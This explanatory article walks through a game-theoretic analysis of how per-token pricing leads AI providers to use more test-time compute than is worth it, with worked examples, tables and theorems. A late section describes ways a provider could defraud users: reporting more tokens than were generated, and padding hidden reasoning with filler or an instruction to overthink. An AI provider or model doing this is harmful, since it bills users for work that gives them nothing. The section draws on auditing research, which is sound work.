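# Why per-token pricing can lead AI providers to use the wrong amount of test-time compute

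## How providers sell model answers, and how a market's losses are measured

Test-time compute is the computation an AI model uses to answer a query, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often answer hard questions better when they run for longer. Few people own the hardware that the largest models need, so most users buy answers from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The provider runs the model and has considerable control over how much computation goes into each answer. It usually charges software developers and businesses by the amount of text the model generates, so answers that use more computation cost them more.

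*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes this market as a game. Each provider picks a compute level for each type of task, perhaps a low one for looking up facts and a high one for mathematics or programming, and users then choose among providers. Whether the outcome is good depends on how providers bill users, who really controls the compute level, and what counts as a loss.

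### Tokens and the bill

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly four characters or three-quarters of an English word, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a tutorial for developers. Providers post a price per million tokens in advance, and they usually charge several times more for text the model generates (output) than for text the user sends (input). In late 2026, according to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, the company charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Google charged $3.75 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash and was due to raise the price to $7.50 on January 1, 2027. Prices vary far more across the whole market. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), Du collected the prices of 318 models in March 2026 and found input prices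 from one cent to $150 per million tokens.

Current models generate much of their output before the answer begins. In these reasoning tokens, the model breaks a problem into steps, tries approaches and checks results. OpenAI does not show them to users of its programming interface (API) but bills them as output tokens, and says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives a simple example in which a model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 300-token answer, and the user is billed for about 3,300 output tokens. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, that comes to 13.2 cents, including 1.2 cents for the visible answer.

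Anthropic and Google bill in the same way. In the sample bill in Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens are thinking, Anthropic's word for reasoning. The customer can choose to see a summary of the thinking or none of it, and pays for the full amount either way. Google also returns at most a summary and charges for the full thoughts.

A user therefore knows the price of a token before sending a query but not the number of tokens. Google's API will count the input tokens in advance on request, as Google's *Understand and count tokens* explains. The user learns the output count only when the response arrives, and by then owes the money. All three companies let users cap the tokens in a response, but if the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the user may get no visible answer, and Google and OpenAI charge for the reasoning anyway. OpenAI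 advises developers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting. A response that used all 25,000 would cost a dollar at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price.

### Three ways to spend more computation

Reasoning tokens come from chain of thought, a method in which the model writes out intermediate steps and bases its answer on them. With this method, using more computation means writing a longer chain, which has room for more steps and more checking.

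In majority voting, the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and the system returns the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three attempts is then right 64.8% of the time, a majority of five 68.3%, and a majority of nine 73.3%. Nine attempts generate about nine times as many tokens as one, but the gain from each extra attempt shrinks. The first two extra attempts add an average of 2.4 percentage points each, while the last four add under 1.3 each. In practice, a model's attempts tend to share mistakes, which reduces the gains further. If each attempt at a two-answer question is right less than half the time, voting makes the result worse.

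In best-of-n sampling, the model also produces several answers (n of them), but a separate model scores each one and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. This method can return a correct answer even when most attempts are wrong. If each attempt is right 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. A perfect scoring model would achieve that accuracy, but real ones sometimes give a wrong answer the highest score, so the actual gain depends on how good the scoring model is.

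Under any of these methods, the provider chooses how much compute to use by setting the length of the chain or the number of attempts. Artola Velasco and colleagues assume that average quality never falls as compute increases, and they cite experiments in which quality typically rises. Their model needs no more specific assumption about how compute affects quality, so a single argument can cover all three methods.

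### Who sets the compute level

Users have more control over test-time compute than they once did, because providers now let developers choose an "effort" or "thinking level" for each request. OpenAI's scale has seven levels, from none to max, though a given model may not accept all of them. Anthropic's *Effort* guide lists five, from low to max. Google's levels vary by model, and Google Cloud lists an extra-high level for Gemini 4 Hydrogen but not for Gemini 4 Carbon. If a developer leaves the setting blank, the request runs at the provider's default.

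| Provider | Model | Levels users can set | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | no "none" or "minimal" | medium |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | low, medium, high, xhigh | high |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 4 Carbon | low, medium, high | medium |
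| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |

Changing a default changes the compute level of every customer who never touched the setting. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5.5, whose default effort level is one below the "high" default of earlier Opus models. API customers who switched to the new model without specifying a level therefore moved to a setting that uses less computation. Users of the Claude app can also choose an effort level, from a menu that marks one option as the default. Many of them pay a flat subscription, so their extra tokens raise Anthropic's costs without raising its revenue.

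Even users who choose an effort level do not set the exact number of tokens a model will use. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the number of tokens used at a given level can change from one model to the next. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking at each level as Claude Sonnet 5, and advises customers to test all the levels again. The amount of reasoning also varies between requests at the same level. A model may do no thinking for a simple factual question and a great deal for difficult debugging. Gemini models adjust in the same way by default. Users cannot turn off this adaptive thinking on Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning.

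Some systems also route requests automatically. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, which used real-time routing to adjust the depth of reasoning. A provider can therefore raise or lower the average computation per answer without announcing a new model or price. Users could see the change in their token counts, but would struggle to tell whether their questions had become harder or the provider had changed its policy.

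None of this shows that providers use their control badly, and their published advice often encourages customers to spend less. Anthropic writes that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of its capability gain at the high setting, and that max often brings only a small gain over the level below it. OpenAI recommends its xhigh setting only to customers whose own tests show a clear benefit. Both companies thus acknowledge that the highest settings can cost much more and add little benefit.

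### What counts as a loss

To judge whether a compute level is too high or too low, we have to compare what the answers are worth with what they cost to produce. Output quality here means the dollar value to the user of a model's answers on a task. For questions with a right answer, it can be estimated from accuracy. If a user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents, a model that is right 80% of the time has an output quality of $1.60 per query. Open-ended tasks such as writing need a satisfaction score instead, and converting that score into dollars is more of a guess. Generation cost is what the provider spends to produce the answer. Output quality and generation cost are both averages over many queries of one type, and both depend on the compute level.

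Write q for output quality, c for generation cost and p for the price the user pays. User value is q − p, and the provider's profit on the query is p − c. Social welfare is the two together:

(q − p) + (p − c) = q − c

The price cancels because it is a transfer, so the provider gains every cent the user loses to a higher price. Take an answer that is worth $1.00 to the user and costs 40 cents to generate. At a price of 50 cents, the user gains 50 cents and the provider gains 10, so welfare is 60 cents. If the provider raises the price to 70 cents, each side gains 30 cents and welfare is still 60. Changing the amount of compute, however, can change welfare. If a longer chain of thought raises the answer's value to $1.05 and its cost to 60 cents, welfare falls to 45 cents whatever the price.

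Welfare, defined this way, does not measure how fairly the gains are divided. A market in which providers keep nearly all the gains can score as well as one in which users do. The price also cancels out only if a sale happens. If the provider in the example asked $1.10 for an answer worth $1.00, a careful user would not buy it, and the 60-cent gain would be lost. Prices also affect which provider users choose, and providers differ in quality and cost. For a whole market, Artola Velasco and colleagues therefore weight each provider's q − c by its share of the queries and add a term for users who buy from nobody.

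The margin is the percentage by which the price exceeds the generation cost, so the 50-cent price above has a margin of 25%. With a fixed margin, a provider earns twice the profit on an answer that costs twice as much to generate. The claim that providers oversupply compute starts from this relationship.

### Equilibrium and the price of anarchy

A provider's total profit depends on its rivals' choices as well as its own, since users can switch providers. Suppose a provider serves half the queries in a market and makes a profit of 10 cents on each. Using more compute would raise that profit to 15 cents per query, but some users would find the answers too expensive and leave. The change raises the provider's total profit only if it keeps more than a third of the market's queries. Its rivals are making similar calculations, and whenever one of them changes its compute level, the profits the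 others can expect from their own options change too.

This process can stop at a Nash equilibrium, a set of compute levels at which no provider could earn more by changing only its own level. The providers need not have agreed on these levels, and the result may not be good for anyone. Two providers in equilibrium might both earn more if they changed their levels together, even though neither would gain by changing alone.

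The price of anarchy measures how much welfare is lost at such an equilibrium. It is the highest achievable social welfare divided by the social welfare at equilibrium. A value of 1 means that self-interested choices cause no loss, and higher values mean larger losses. The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the idea in 1999, in a study of networks whose users each choose a route for their own traffic. "Anarchy" refers to the absence of a central planner who could assign the routes, or here the compute levels.

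A game can have several equilibria. The price of anarchy is usually defined using the worst of them, so it bounds how much welfare can be lost at any equilibrium. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that their game may have more than one equilibrium, but they divide by welfare at equilibrium without specifying the worst one. If there are several, their figure applies to the one the market reached, and another might be worse.

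Artola Velasco and colleagues report that simulated markets are "up to 19%" inefficient, which corresponds to a price of anarchy of 1.19. Equilibrium welfare is then 1/1.19, or about 84%, of the best achievable, so the market loses about 16% of the welfare it could have had. The 19% is the same loss as a share of equilibrium welfare. The ratio also depends on how much users value the answers. A loss of 16 cents from a possible $1.00 of welfare gives a price of anarchy of 1.19, while the same loss from a possible $10.00 gives less than 1.02. Any estimate of the price of anarchy in this market therefore depends on an assumption about what a correct answer is worth.

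A provider that sells by the token will tend to choose the compute level that earns it the most, given its rivals and users. That may not be the level that maximizes social welfare, which is the one where output quality exceeds generation cost by the most.

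## The case that per-token prices reward too much compute: an example with two providers

Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that providers who charge for compute gain by using more of it, even when the extra compute adds little to answer quality, and that competition does not reliably stop them. In their introductory example, two providers compete for the same set of queries, such as requests to diagnose patients from their medical records. Each can run its model at a low compute level, where the model answers directly, or at a high one, where it first writes out a chain of thought.

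### The two offers

At the low level of compute, Provider 1's model is right 70% of the time and an average answer costs 25 cents to generate. At the high level, it is right 90% of the time and an average answer costs $1. Provider 2's model is right 50% of the time at the low level, where an answer costs 50 cents, and 95% of the time at the high level, where an answer costs $10. Both providers charge 25% more than an answer costs them to generate, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents.

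At Provider 1's low compute level, 70 points of accuracy at two cents each give an output quality of $1.40. The price is 1.25 times the 25-cent cost, or $0.3125, so user value is $1.0875 and the provider's profit is $0.0625. Welfare is the sum of user value and profit, $1.15. The same steps give the other rows below, where profit means what the provider earns on a query if the user chooses that provider.

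| Offer | Output quality | Generation cost | Price | User value | Profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | $1.40 | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
| Provider 1, high | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Provider 2, low | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| Provider 2, high | $1.90 | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

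The user is perfectly rational, meaning they know what each offer is worth and always take the most valuable one. Even Provider 1's worse offer is worth 55 cents to the user, while Provider 2's better offer is worth 37.5 cents, so the user buys from Provider 1 whatever compute levels the providers choose.

### Why Provider 1 chooses the high level

Provider 1 keeps every query at either level, so it chooses the high level, which earns it 25 cents per query instead of 6.25 cents. Provider 2 cannot attract the user at either of its levels. Neither provider can gain by switching levels, so the market is in a Nash equilibrium.

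The high level gives the user 20 more points of accuracy, worth 40 cents, but costs 75 cents more to generate, so welfare falls by 35 cents. The user pays 93.75 cents more and ends up 53.75 cents worse off, while Provider 1 ends up 18.75 cents better off. Welfare at equilibrium is $0.80, about 30% below the best achievable welfare of $1.15, so the price of anarchy is 1.15/0.80 = 1.4375.

Nobody has misled the user. They would prefer Provider 1's low level but cannot buy it, and the high level is still a better deal than anything Provider 2 sells. The example fits poorly when developers can set the effort level themselves, since they could ask for less, and better when the provider chooses it, for instance through a default or automatic routing.

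### Changing one number at a time

The loss depends on the numbers in the example, as two illustrations show. Each changes only one of the original figures.

**(a) A stronger rival.** Suppose Provider 2's low level costs 30 cents to run instead of 50. The price of that level falls to 37.5 cents and its value to the user rises to 62.5 cents, more than the 55 cents that Provider 1 offers at its high level. Provider 1 would lose every query if it stayed there, so it drops to its low level. There it offers the user a value of $1.0875 and keeps the user's queries, earning 6.25 cents on each. Welfare returns to $1.15 and the price of anarchy is 1. The user gains 53.75 cents per query from the stronger competition without ever buying from Provider 2. Any cost below 36 cents at Provider 2's low level would have the same effect.

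The loss vanishes only because Provider 1 has two levels to choose from. Suppose it also had a medium level that was right 80% of the time and cost 50 cents. That level would offer the user 97.5 cents, more than Provider 2's 62.5, and earn Provider 1 a profit of 12.5 cents, twice what the low level earns. Provider 1 would choose it, giving welfare of $1.10 and a price of anarchy of about 1.05. A stronger rival limits how much compute Provider 1 can use without losing the user, but some waste can remain below that limit.

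**(b) More valuable accuracy.** In this case, Provider 2's cost is again 50 cents, but each point of accuracy is worth five cents instead of two. Welfare is $3.25 at Provider 1's low level and $3.50 at its high level. Provider 1 still chooses the high level because it earns more there, but that level is now also best for the two sides together, so there is no loss.

The high level adds 20 points of accuracy and 75 cents of cost, so it is worth running if a point is worth more than 75/20 = 3.75 cents. The user's break-even is higher, at about 4.7 cents, because the user pays the provider's margin as well as the cost. If a point is worth four cents, the high level leaves the user 13.75 cents worse off than the low level, but Provider 1 gains 18.75 cents, so welfare rises by five cents. A user can therefore be right to object to paying for extra compute even when it is worth more than it costs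 to produce.

The loss also disappears when the user values each point very little. If a point is worth one cent, an answer from the high level is worth less than its price, so a user who can decline to buy it would. Provider 1 then has to offer the low level to sell anything.

| Value of one point | User value at low / high | Provider 1 chooses | Welfare at low / high | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
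| 1 cent | $0.3875 / −$0.35 | low | $0.45 / −$0.10 | 1 |
| 2 cents | $1.0875 / $0.55 | high | $1.15 / $0.80 | 1.44 |
| 3 cents | $1.7875 / $1.45 | high | $1.85 / $1.70 | 1.09 |
| 4 cents | $2.4875 / $2.35 | high | $2.55 / $2.60 | 1 |
| 5 cents | $3.1875 / $3.25 | high | $3.25 / $3.50 | 1 |

If the other numbers stay the same, a loss occurs only when a point is worth between about 1.6 and 3.75 cents. The loss is worst at the bottom of that range, where the user is close to switching to Provider 2 and the price of anarchy is just over 2.

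### Three conditions for the loss

The example produces a loss because Provider 1's profit rises with compute, its rival is too weak to take its users, and the extra quality is worth less than it costs. Artola Velasco and colleagues extend the argument to markets with many providers, but these conditions are easiest to examine with two.

**Profit rises with compute.** Artola Velasco and colleagues assume this throughout because a provider is unlikely to sell compute for less than it costs. Economists have studied the resulting incentive in trades such as medicine and car repair. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) modelled experts who sell a cheap and an expensive treatment to customers who can see which one they received but not which one they needed. If the expensive treatment has the larger markup in dollars, the expert always provides it.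 The two markups must be equal for the expert to have no reason to provide the wrong treatment. A fixed percentage margin makes the markup larger on the expensive one. If Provider 1 instead added a flat 6.25 cents to its cost at both levels, it would charge $1.0625 for the high level and gain nothing by choosing it.

The condition concerns compute, and a higher effort setting does not always use more of it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the standard test setup for a benchmark of interactive reasoning puzzles, the model scored 17.5% at low effort for $38,166 and 62.7% at max effort for $26,098. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found something similar when they switched reasoning off. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna, a smaller OpenAI model, solved at every setting, running it with no reasoning cost 4.58 times as much as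 running it at low effort, because each task took 21.5 calls to the model instead of 5.4. In such cases a provider paid by the token earns more from the lower setting. On the ARC puzzles, the provider would earn more for much worse results, whereas the extra compute in the two-provider example at least improves the answers.

**The rival is weak.** Provider 1 can use the high level only because Provider 2 offers the user less than 55 cents of value. Provider 1 would also have to drop to its low level if the user could get 60 cents of value by doing the task without a model. Competition can differ from task to task, and Artola Velasco and colleagues treat each type of task as a separate game. A provider with close rivals in programming but none in medical diagnosis could use too much compute for diagnosis while keeping compute low for programming.

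**The extra quality is worth less than it costs.** Whether this holds in practice depends on how quickly the returns to compute shrink. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, since replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra, at five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores and the output tokens the model used at each level, all sold at the same price per token:

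| Effort | Index score | Output tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 10.3 |
| medium | 52 | 18.2 |
| high | 55 | 25.6 |
| xhigh | 55 | 32.3 |
| max | 57 | 54.3 |

Raising effort from low to medium took about 0.9 million extra tokens for each point gained, while raising it from high to max took more than 14 million. Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $1.42 for low effort and $6.24 for max, so a customer who switched from low to max paid about 34 cents more per task for each extra point. A law firm might gladly pay $5 more for a slightly better contract review, but a company sorting customer emails probably would not.

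The extra compute may add nothing on easy tasks. To isolate such cases, Sun and colleagues compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, the average cost of such a task for GPT-5.6-sol rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort. Much of the increase came from input tokens, because the model made nearly twice as many calls and reprocessed a growing history each time. But these tasks were known to be easy only afterwards, and a customer who did not know which problems would need more effort might reasonably have paid for it on all of them.

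Similar evidence comes from inside the chain of thought. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes tests of six models in which researchers interrupted the reasoning at regular intervals and sampled answers to measure accuracy at each point. On average, about 64% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy had reached its measured peak. This figure also relies on hindsight, since the location of the peak is unknown while the model is reasoning. The measured peak is also partly due to luck, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. A provider therefore could not simply cut 64% of the tokens and keep the accuracy.

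Together, these measurements make it likely that the top compute levels cost more than they are worth on many ordinary tasks. They do not show that providers choose those levels to earn more. In the first two studies, the testers set the effort levels, and OpenAI's default for GPT-6 Astra was medium, below the point where the returns in the table become very small.

### Waste is different from fraud

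Provider 1 acts honestly in the example. At the high level, its model generates every token on the bill, and the user gets more accurate answers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this overtreatment, which means the customer receives an expensive service whose extra benefit is smaller than its extra cost. A garage overtreats a customer if it replaces an engine that only needed adjusting. They call it overcharging if the garage adjusts the engine but charges for a new one.

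The two have different effects on welfare. Suppose Provider 1 ran its low level but exaggerated the token count and billed the user $1.00 instead of $0.3125. The user would get 40 cents of value, still slightly more than Provider 2 offers, and Provider 1 would make 75 cents. Welfare would remain $1.15, because the false bill only transfers money from the user to Provider 1. The user would be worse off than with the honest high level, but the price of anarchy would still be 1. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that overcharging can also reduce welfare over time, because customers who have paid too much put off buying again.

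Exaggerating the count would also earn Provider 1 three times as much as honestly running the high level, because it would not have to pay for the extra compute. A seller who can safely overcharge therefore has little reason to overtreat. The incentive to waste compute matters most when providers report their tokens honestly, by choice or because somebody can check. Making the counts verifiable would deal with false bills, but Provider 1 would still have the same reason to choose the high level. Sun and colleagues write that "even accurately billed computation may be unnecessary".

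A provider can falsify a token count without inventing any text. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model produces the word "Morocco" as a single token and the provider reports three shorter tokens that display as the same word to the user.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a provider that reports more tokens than its model generated and one that pads the hidden reasoning with repeated steps or filler. Its definition of padding includes a hidden instruction telling the model to think in as many steps as it can. Padding is harder to classify because the provider does pay to generate the extra tokens, but they do not help the user. If Provider 1 padded its low-level answers until they cost 50 cents, with no gain in accuracy, its profit would double to 12.5 cents and welfare would fall from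 $1.15 to $0.90. An auditor who compared the bill with the number of tokens generated would find nothing wrong.

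## The same argument for many providers: equilibrium and the price of anarchy

In the two-provider example, Provider 1 could raise its compute without losing the user. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that this can happen with any number of providers. They prove that such a market has an equilibrium, work out which compute level the leading provider uses at that equilibrium if users choose well, and give a formula for the least welfare the market can lose.

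### The model

N providers compete for one type of task. Each runs a different model and picks a compute level θ from the same finite list. At that level, provider i's answers have an average quality q_i(θ), generation cost c_i(θ) and price p_i(θ). Per-token prices are fixed, so a provider cannot cut them to attract users and can change its average price only by changing its compute level.

Artola Velasco and colleagues again assume that profit per query, p_i(θ) − c_i(θ), rises with compute and that quality never falls as compute increases. Their results on where the market settles need only the first of these assumptions, so they also cover a model whose answers get worse when it uses too much compute. A third assumption is that all users place the same value on an answer.

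Users compare the values that providers offer, V_i = q_i − p_i, with each other and with V_0, the value of buying from nobody. No two providers ever offer exactly the same value. If s_i is provider i's share of the queries, its total profit per query in the market is

U_i = s_i × (p_i − c_i)

With perfectly rational users, one provider has a share of 1 and the others have 0. For less reliable users, the model uses a softmax rule, which turns values into shares:

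s_i = e^(βV_i) / (e^(βV_0) + e^(βV_1) + … + e^(βV_N))

Here β is user rationality. Under this rule, a provider whose offer is worth five cents more than a rival's gets about 1.05 times as many queries as the rival if β is 1, 2.7 times as many if β is 20, and 148 times as many if β is 100. If β is zero, every provider gets the same share whatever it offers. Because β multiplies an amount in dollars, users with the same β choose more carefully when large sums are at stake than when answers cost a fraction of a cent.

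A small invented market with three providers shows how the theorems work. Each provider has three compute levels and a margin of 25%.

| Offer | Output quality | Generation cost | Price | User value | Profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.75 | $0.05 | $0.80 |
| A, medium | $1.15 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.65 | $0.10 | $0.75 |
| A, high | $1.30 | $0.80 | $1.00 | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
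| B, low | $0.80 | $0.16 | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.04 | $0.64 |
| B, medium | $0.90 | $0.32 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.08 | $0.58 |
| B, high | $1.00 | $0.64 | $0.80 | $0.20 | $0.16 | $0.36 |
| C, low | $0.55 | $0.08 | $0.10 | $0.45 | $0.02 | $0.47 |
| C, medium | $0.72 | $0.16 | $0.20 | $0.52 | $0.04 | $0.56 |
| C, high | $0.75 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.10 | $0.35 |

Welfare is highest, at 80 cents per query, when A serves everyone at its low level. That is also the offer users like best.

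### Theorem 1: the market settles down

Suppose providers take turns changing their compute levels, and each changes only if it gains. In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, this never ends, because the losing player can win by switching, and then the other player wants to switch too. Theorem 1 rules out such cycles among providers.

The proof uses a potential, a single number calculated from all the providers' choices that rises whenever one of them makes a profitable change. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the theory of games with this property in 1996. With a finite number of providers and compute levels, there are finitely many combinations of choices, and none can recur if the potential keeps rising. The changes must therefore stop, and they stop only when no provider can gain by changing its own choice, which is a Nash equilibrium. In the lecture slides *Potential Games*,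 Yildiz (2024) gives the general result and notes that the sequence of changes can be no longer than the number of combinations.

That limit can be very large, since nine providers with seven levels each have more than 40 million combinations. But in experiments by Artola Velasco and colleagues, a simulated market of that size settled in 44 steps.

For perfectly rational users, the potential is

Φ = log(leader's profit per query) + C × (second-highest value on offer)

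where the leader is the provider currently serving the users and C is a large constant. There are only two ways to make a profitable change. The leader can move to a more profitable level and stay in the lead, which raises the first term and leaves the second alone. Or another provider can overtake the leader. The old leader's offer then becomes the second-highest, so the second term rises. The new leader may earn less per query than the old one did, but C is large enough for the rise in the second term to outweigh any such fall.

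In the example, suppose all three providers start at their high levels:

| Change | Leader | Leader's profit | Second-highest value | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| B moves to medium | B | $0.08 | $0.30 | $0.58 |
| C moves to medium | C | $0.04 | $0.50 | $0.56 |
| B moves to low | B | $0.04 | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| A moves to low | A | $0.05 | $0.60 | $0.80 |
| A moves to medium | A | $0.10 | $0.60 | $0.75 |

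In each of the first four changes, one provider overtakes another and the second-highest value rises. In the last change, A keeps the lead and doubles its profit. After that, no provider can gain by changing its level. B's and C's best offers are worth less to users than A's medium level, and A would lose its users to B if it moved to high.

Welfare rises over most of this path because competition forces the providers to reduce their wastefully high levels of compute. But it falls twice, including in the last step, when the market leaves the best possible outcome. This can happen because the providers' profitable changes always increase the potential, which does not measure welfare.

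For softmax users, the potential is

Φ = Σ log(p_i − c_i) + β Σ V_i − log(e^(βV_0) + Σ e^(βV_i))

with each sum running over all the providers. This formula comes from taking the logarithm of one provider's total profit, which gives log(p_i − c_i) + βV_i minus the last term. The potential then adds the other providers' profits and values. Those stay the same when provider i moves alone, so the potential changes by exactly as much as the logarithm of provider i's total profit.

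Artola Velasco and colleagues compare each step to a minor release, in which a provider adjusts how its model uses test-time compute without retraining it. The theorem covers only changes made one at a time, with prices, costs and quality held fixed. If a provider launches a better model or changes its prices, a new game begins, and the market may not settle before the next such change.

### Theorem 2: the strongest provider uses as much compute as its rivals allow

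Artola Velasco and colleagues call the provider that can offer users the highest value the dominant provider. By their Theorem 2, if users are perfectly rational, this provider serves all the queries in every equilibrium. It uses the highest compute level that still gives users more value than any rival could offer.

If B or C were serving the users, A could switch to its low level, which is worth more to users than anything B or C can offer, and start making a profit. A must therefore be the leader in any equilibrium. Its offer must also be worth more than 60 cents, or B could overtake it by moving to its own low level. Only A's low and medium levels meet this condition, and A earns more at medium. As with two providers, users' option of buying from nobody limits the leader just as a rival's offer does.

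The price of anarchy in the example is 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07. Adding providers does not lower it unless one of them can offer users more than 65 cents, because weak rivals, however many there are, restrain A no more than B does alone. But a copy of A's model with a slightly higher price would force A down to its low level.

A would earn 20 cents per query at its high level, but it cannot move there as long as B or C offers more than 30 cents of value. Theorem 2 therefore adds the condition that, if the dominant provider has a more profitable level that its rivals' best offer would beat, at least one rival must actually make an offer good enough to stop it from moving there. That rival sells nothing and would earn the same zero profit from a worse offer, so it has no incentive either to keep its offer or to change it. If B and C both moved to their high levels, A could do the same and double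 its profit.

Price competition follows a similar logic. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives an example of two providers with equally good answers, one with costs of one cent per token and the other four. If they can set prices for the task, the cheaper one wins by charging about four cents, just low enough to keep its rival out. The winner's advantage becomes profit, whereas in the compute game A can exploit its lead only by generating more tokens. When A moves from low to medium compute, users lose 10 cents per query, A gains five, and the other five are wasted.

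Users would choose A's low level if they could. In *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026) model a single provider whose users can change the amount of reasoning. They find that the default affects the amount used only if users value the convenience of keeping it.

Theorem 2 also implies that the price of anarchy is the same whichever equilibrium is used to calculate it. The example has eight equilibria, because B and C can use any combination of levels except high for both. A serves everyone at medium in all eight, so welfare is always 75 cents. Welfare is also the same across equilibria in any other market with perfectly rational users, because only the rivals' levels can differ, and the rivals have no customers.

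### Theorem 3: what changes when users make mistakes

With softmax users, every provider serves some queries, and no simple formula gives their compute levels at equilibrium. If β is close to zero, users barely react to what providers offer, so each provider does best by choosing its highest level. As β rises, a provider loses more of its users by making a bad offer.

Theorem 3 shows that when β is above some finite threshold, every equilibrium with softmax users is also an equilibrium with perfectly rational ones, so the dominant provider uses the level given by Theorem 2. The proof uses the fact that there are finitely many combinations of levels. This means there is a smallest nonzero amount by which a provider's total profit can differ between two outcomes with perfectly rational users. If β is high enough, the softmax rule changes each provider's profit by less than half that amount,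 so any change of level that raises a provider's profit with perfectly rational users also raises it with softmax users. At a softmax equilibrium, no provider can raise its profit by changing its level, so none could with perfectly rational users either.

The required β depends on how close the providers' offers are. Each share differs from its value under perfect rationality by at most N × e^(−βδ), where δ is the smallest gap between two providers' offers. In the example, the smallest gap is two cents, between C's medium level and B's medium level, so the proof guarantees the result only for β above about 205. The next table, which assumes that buying from nobody is worth zero, shows that the conclusion already holds at much lower values of β.

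| β | Levels used by A, B and C | Queries A serves | Welfare at equilibrium | Best achievable welfare | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high, high, high | 28% | $0.322 | $0.574 | 1.78 |
| 5 | medium, medium, medium | 49% | $0.647 | $0.728 | 1.12 |
| 20 | medium, low, medium | 69% | $0.712 | $0.800 | 1.12 |
| 100 | medium, low, medium | 99% | $0.749 | $0.800 | 1.07 |
| perfectly rational | medium, various | 100% | $0.750 | $0.800 | 1.07 |

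When β is 1, all three providers use their highest compute level, which could not be an equilibrium with perfectly rational users. In every row where β is 5 or more, A uses the medium level. When β is 20, A already uses the level that Theorem 2 predicts, but nearly a third of the queries still go to other providers, mostly B. Theorem 3 is about compute levels, so a market can satisfy it and still lose welfare because users pick the wrong provider.

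User mistakes also give B and C a reason to keep their offers attractive. When β is 20 or 100, both use the level that users value most, since this wins them the most customers who choose by mistake. The drift that could let A use its high level is therefore less likely when a few users choose badly than when none do.

### Theorem 4: a lower bound on the loss

With softmax users, it is hard to find the combination of compute levels that gives the highest welfare, because each provider's level affects how many users go to the others. When β is 5 in the example, welfare is 70.6 cents if every provider uses the level at which its own q − c is highest. It rises to 72.8 cents if B and C use their wasteful high levels, because their offers become worse and more users choose A.

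Artola Velasco and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing equilibrium with the simpler case in which every provider uses its own best level for welfare. Let W* be q − c for the provider whose offer users like most in that case, and let W† be q − c for the provider whose offer they like most at equilibrium. Theorem 4 states that, up to higher-order terms,

price of anarchy ≥ 1 + (W* − W†)/W* + f(β)

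The fraction is the share of W* that is lost at equilibrium. The term f(β) adjusts for user mistakes and shrinks exponentially as β rises. With perfectly rational users, f(β) is zero, and the bound for the three-provider market is 1 + 0.05/0.80 = 1.0625, just under the true value of 1.067.

The phrase "up to higher-order terms" means that the proof uses an approximation that is accurate when the loss and the effect of user mistakes are small. If x is the share of W* that is lost, the exact ratio is 1/(1 − x), and the formula keeps only 1 + x. For perfectly rational users, this never overstates the ratio, since 1 + x is never larger than 1/(1 − x), but it understates it substantially when the loss is large. In the two-provider example, the formula gives 1.30 when the price of anarchy is 1.44.

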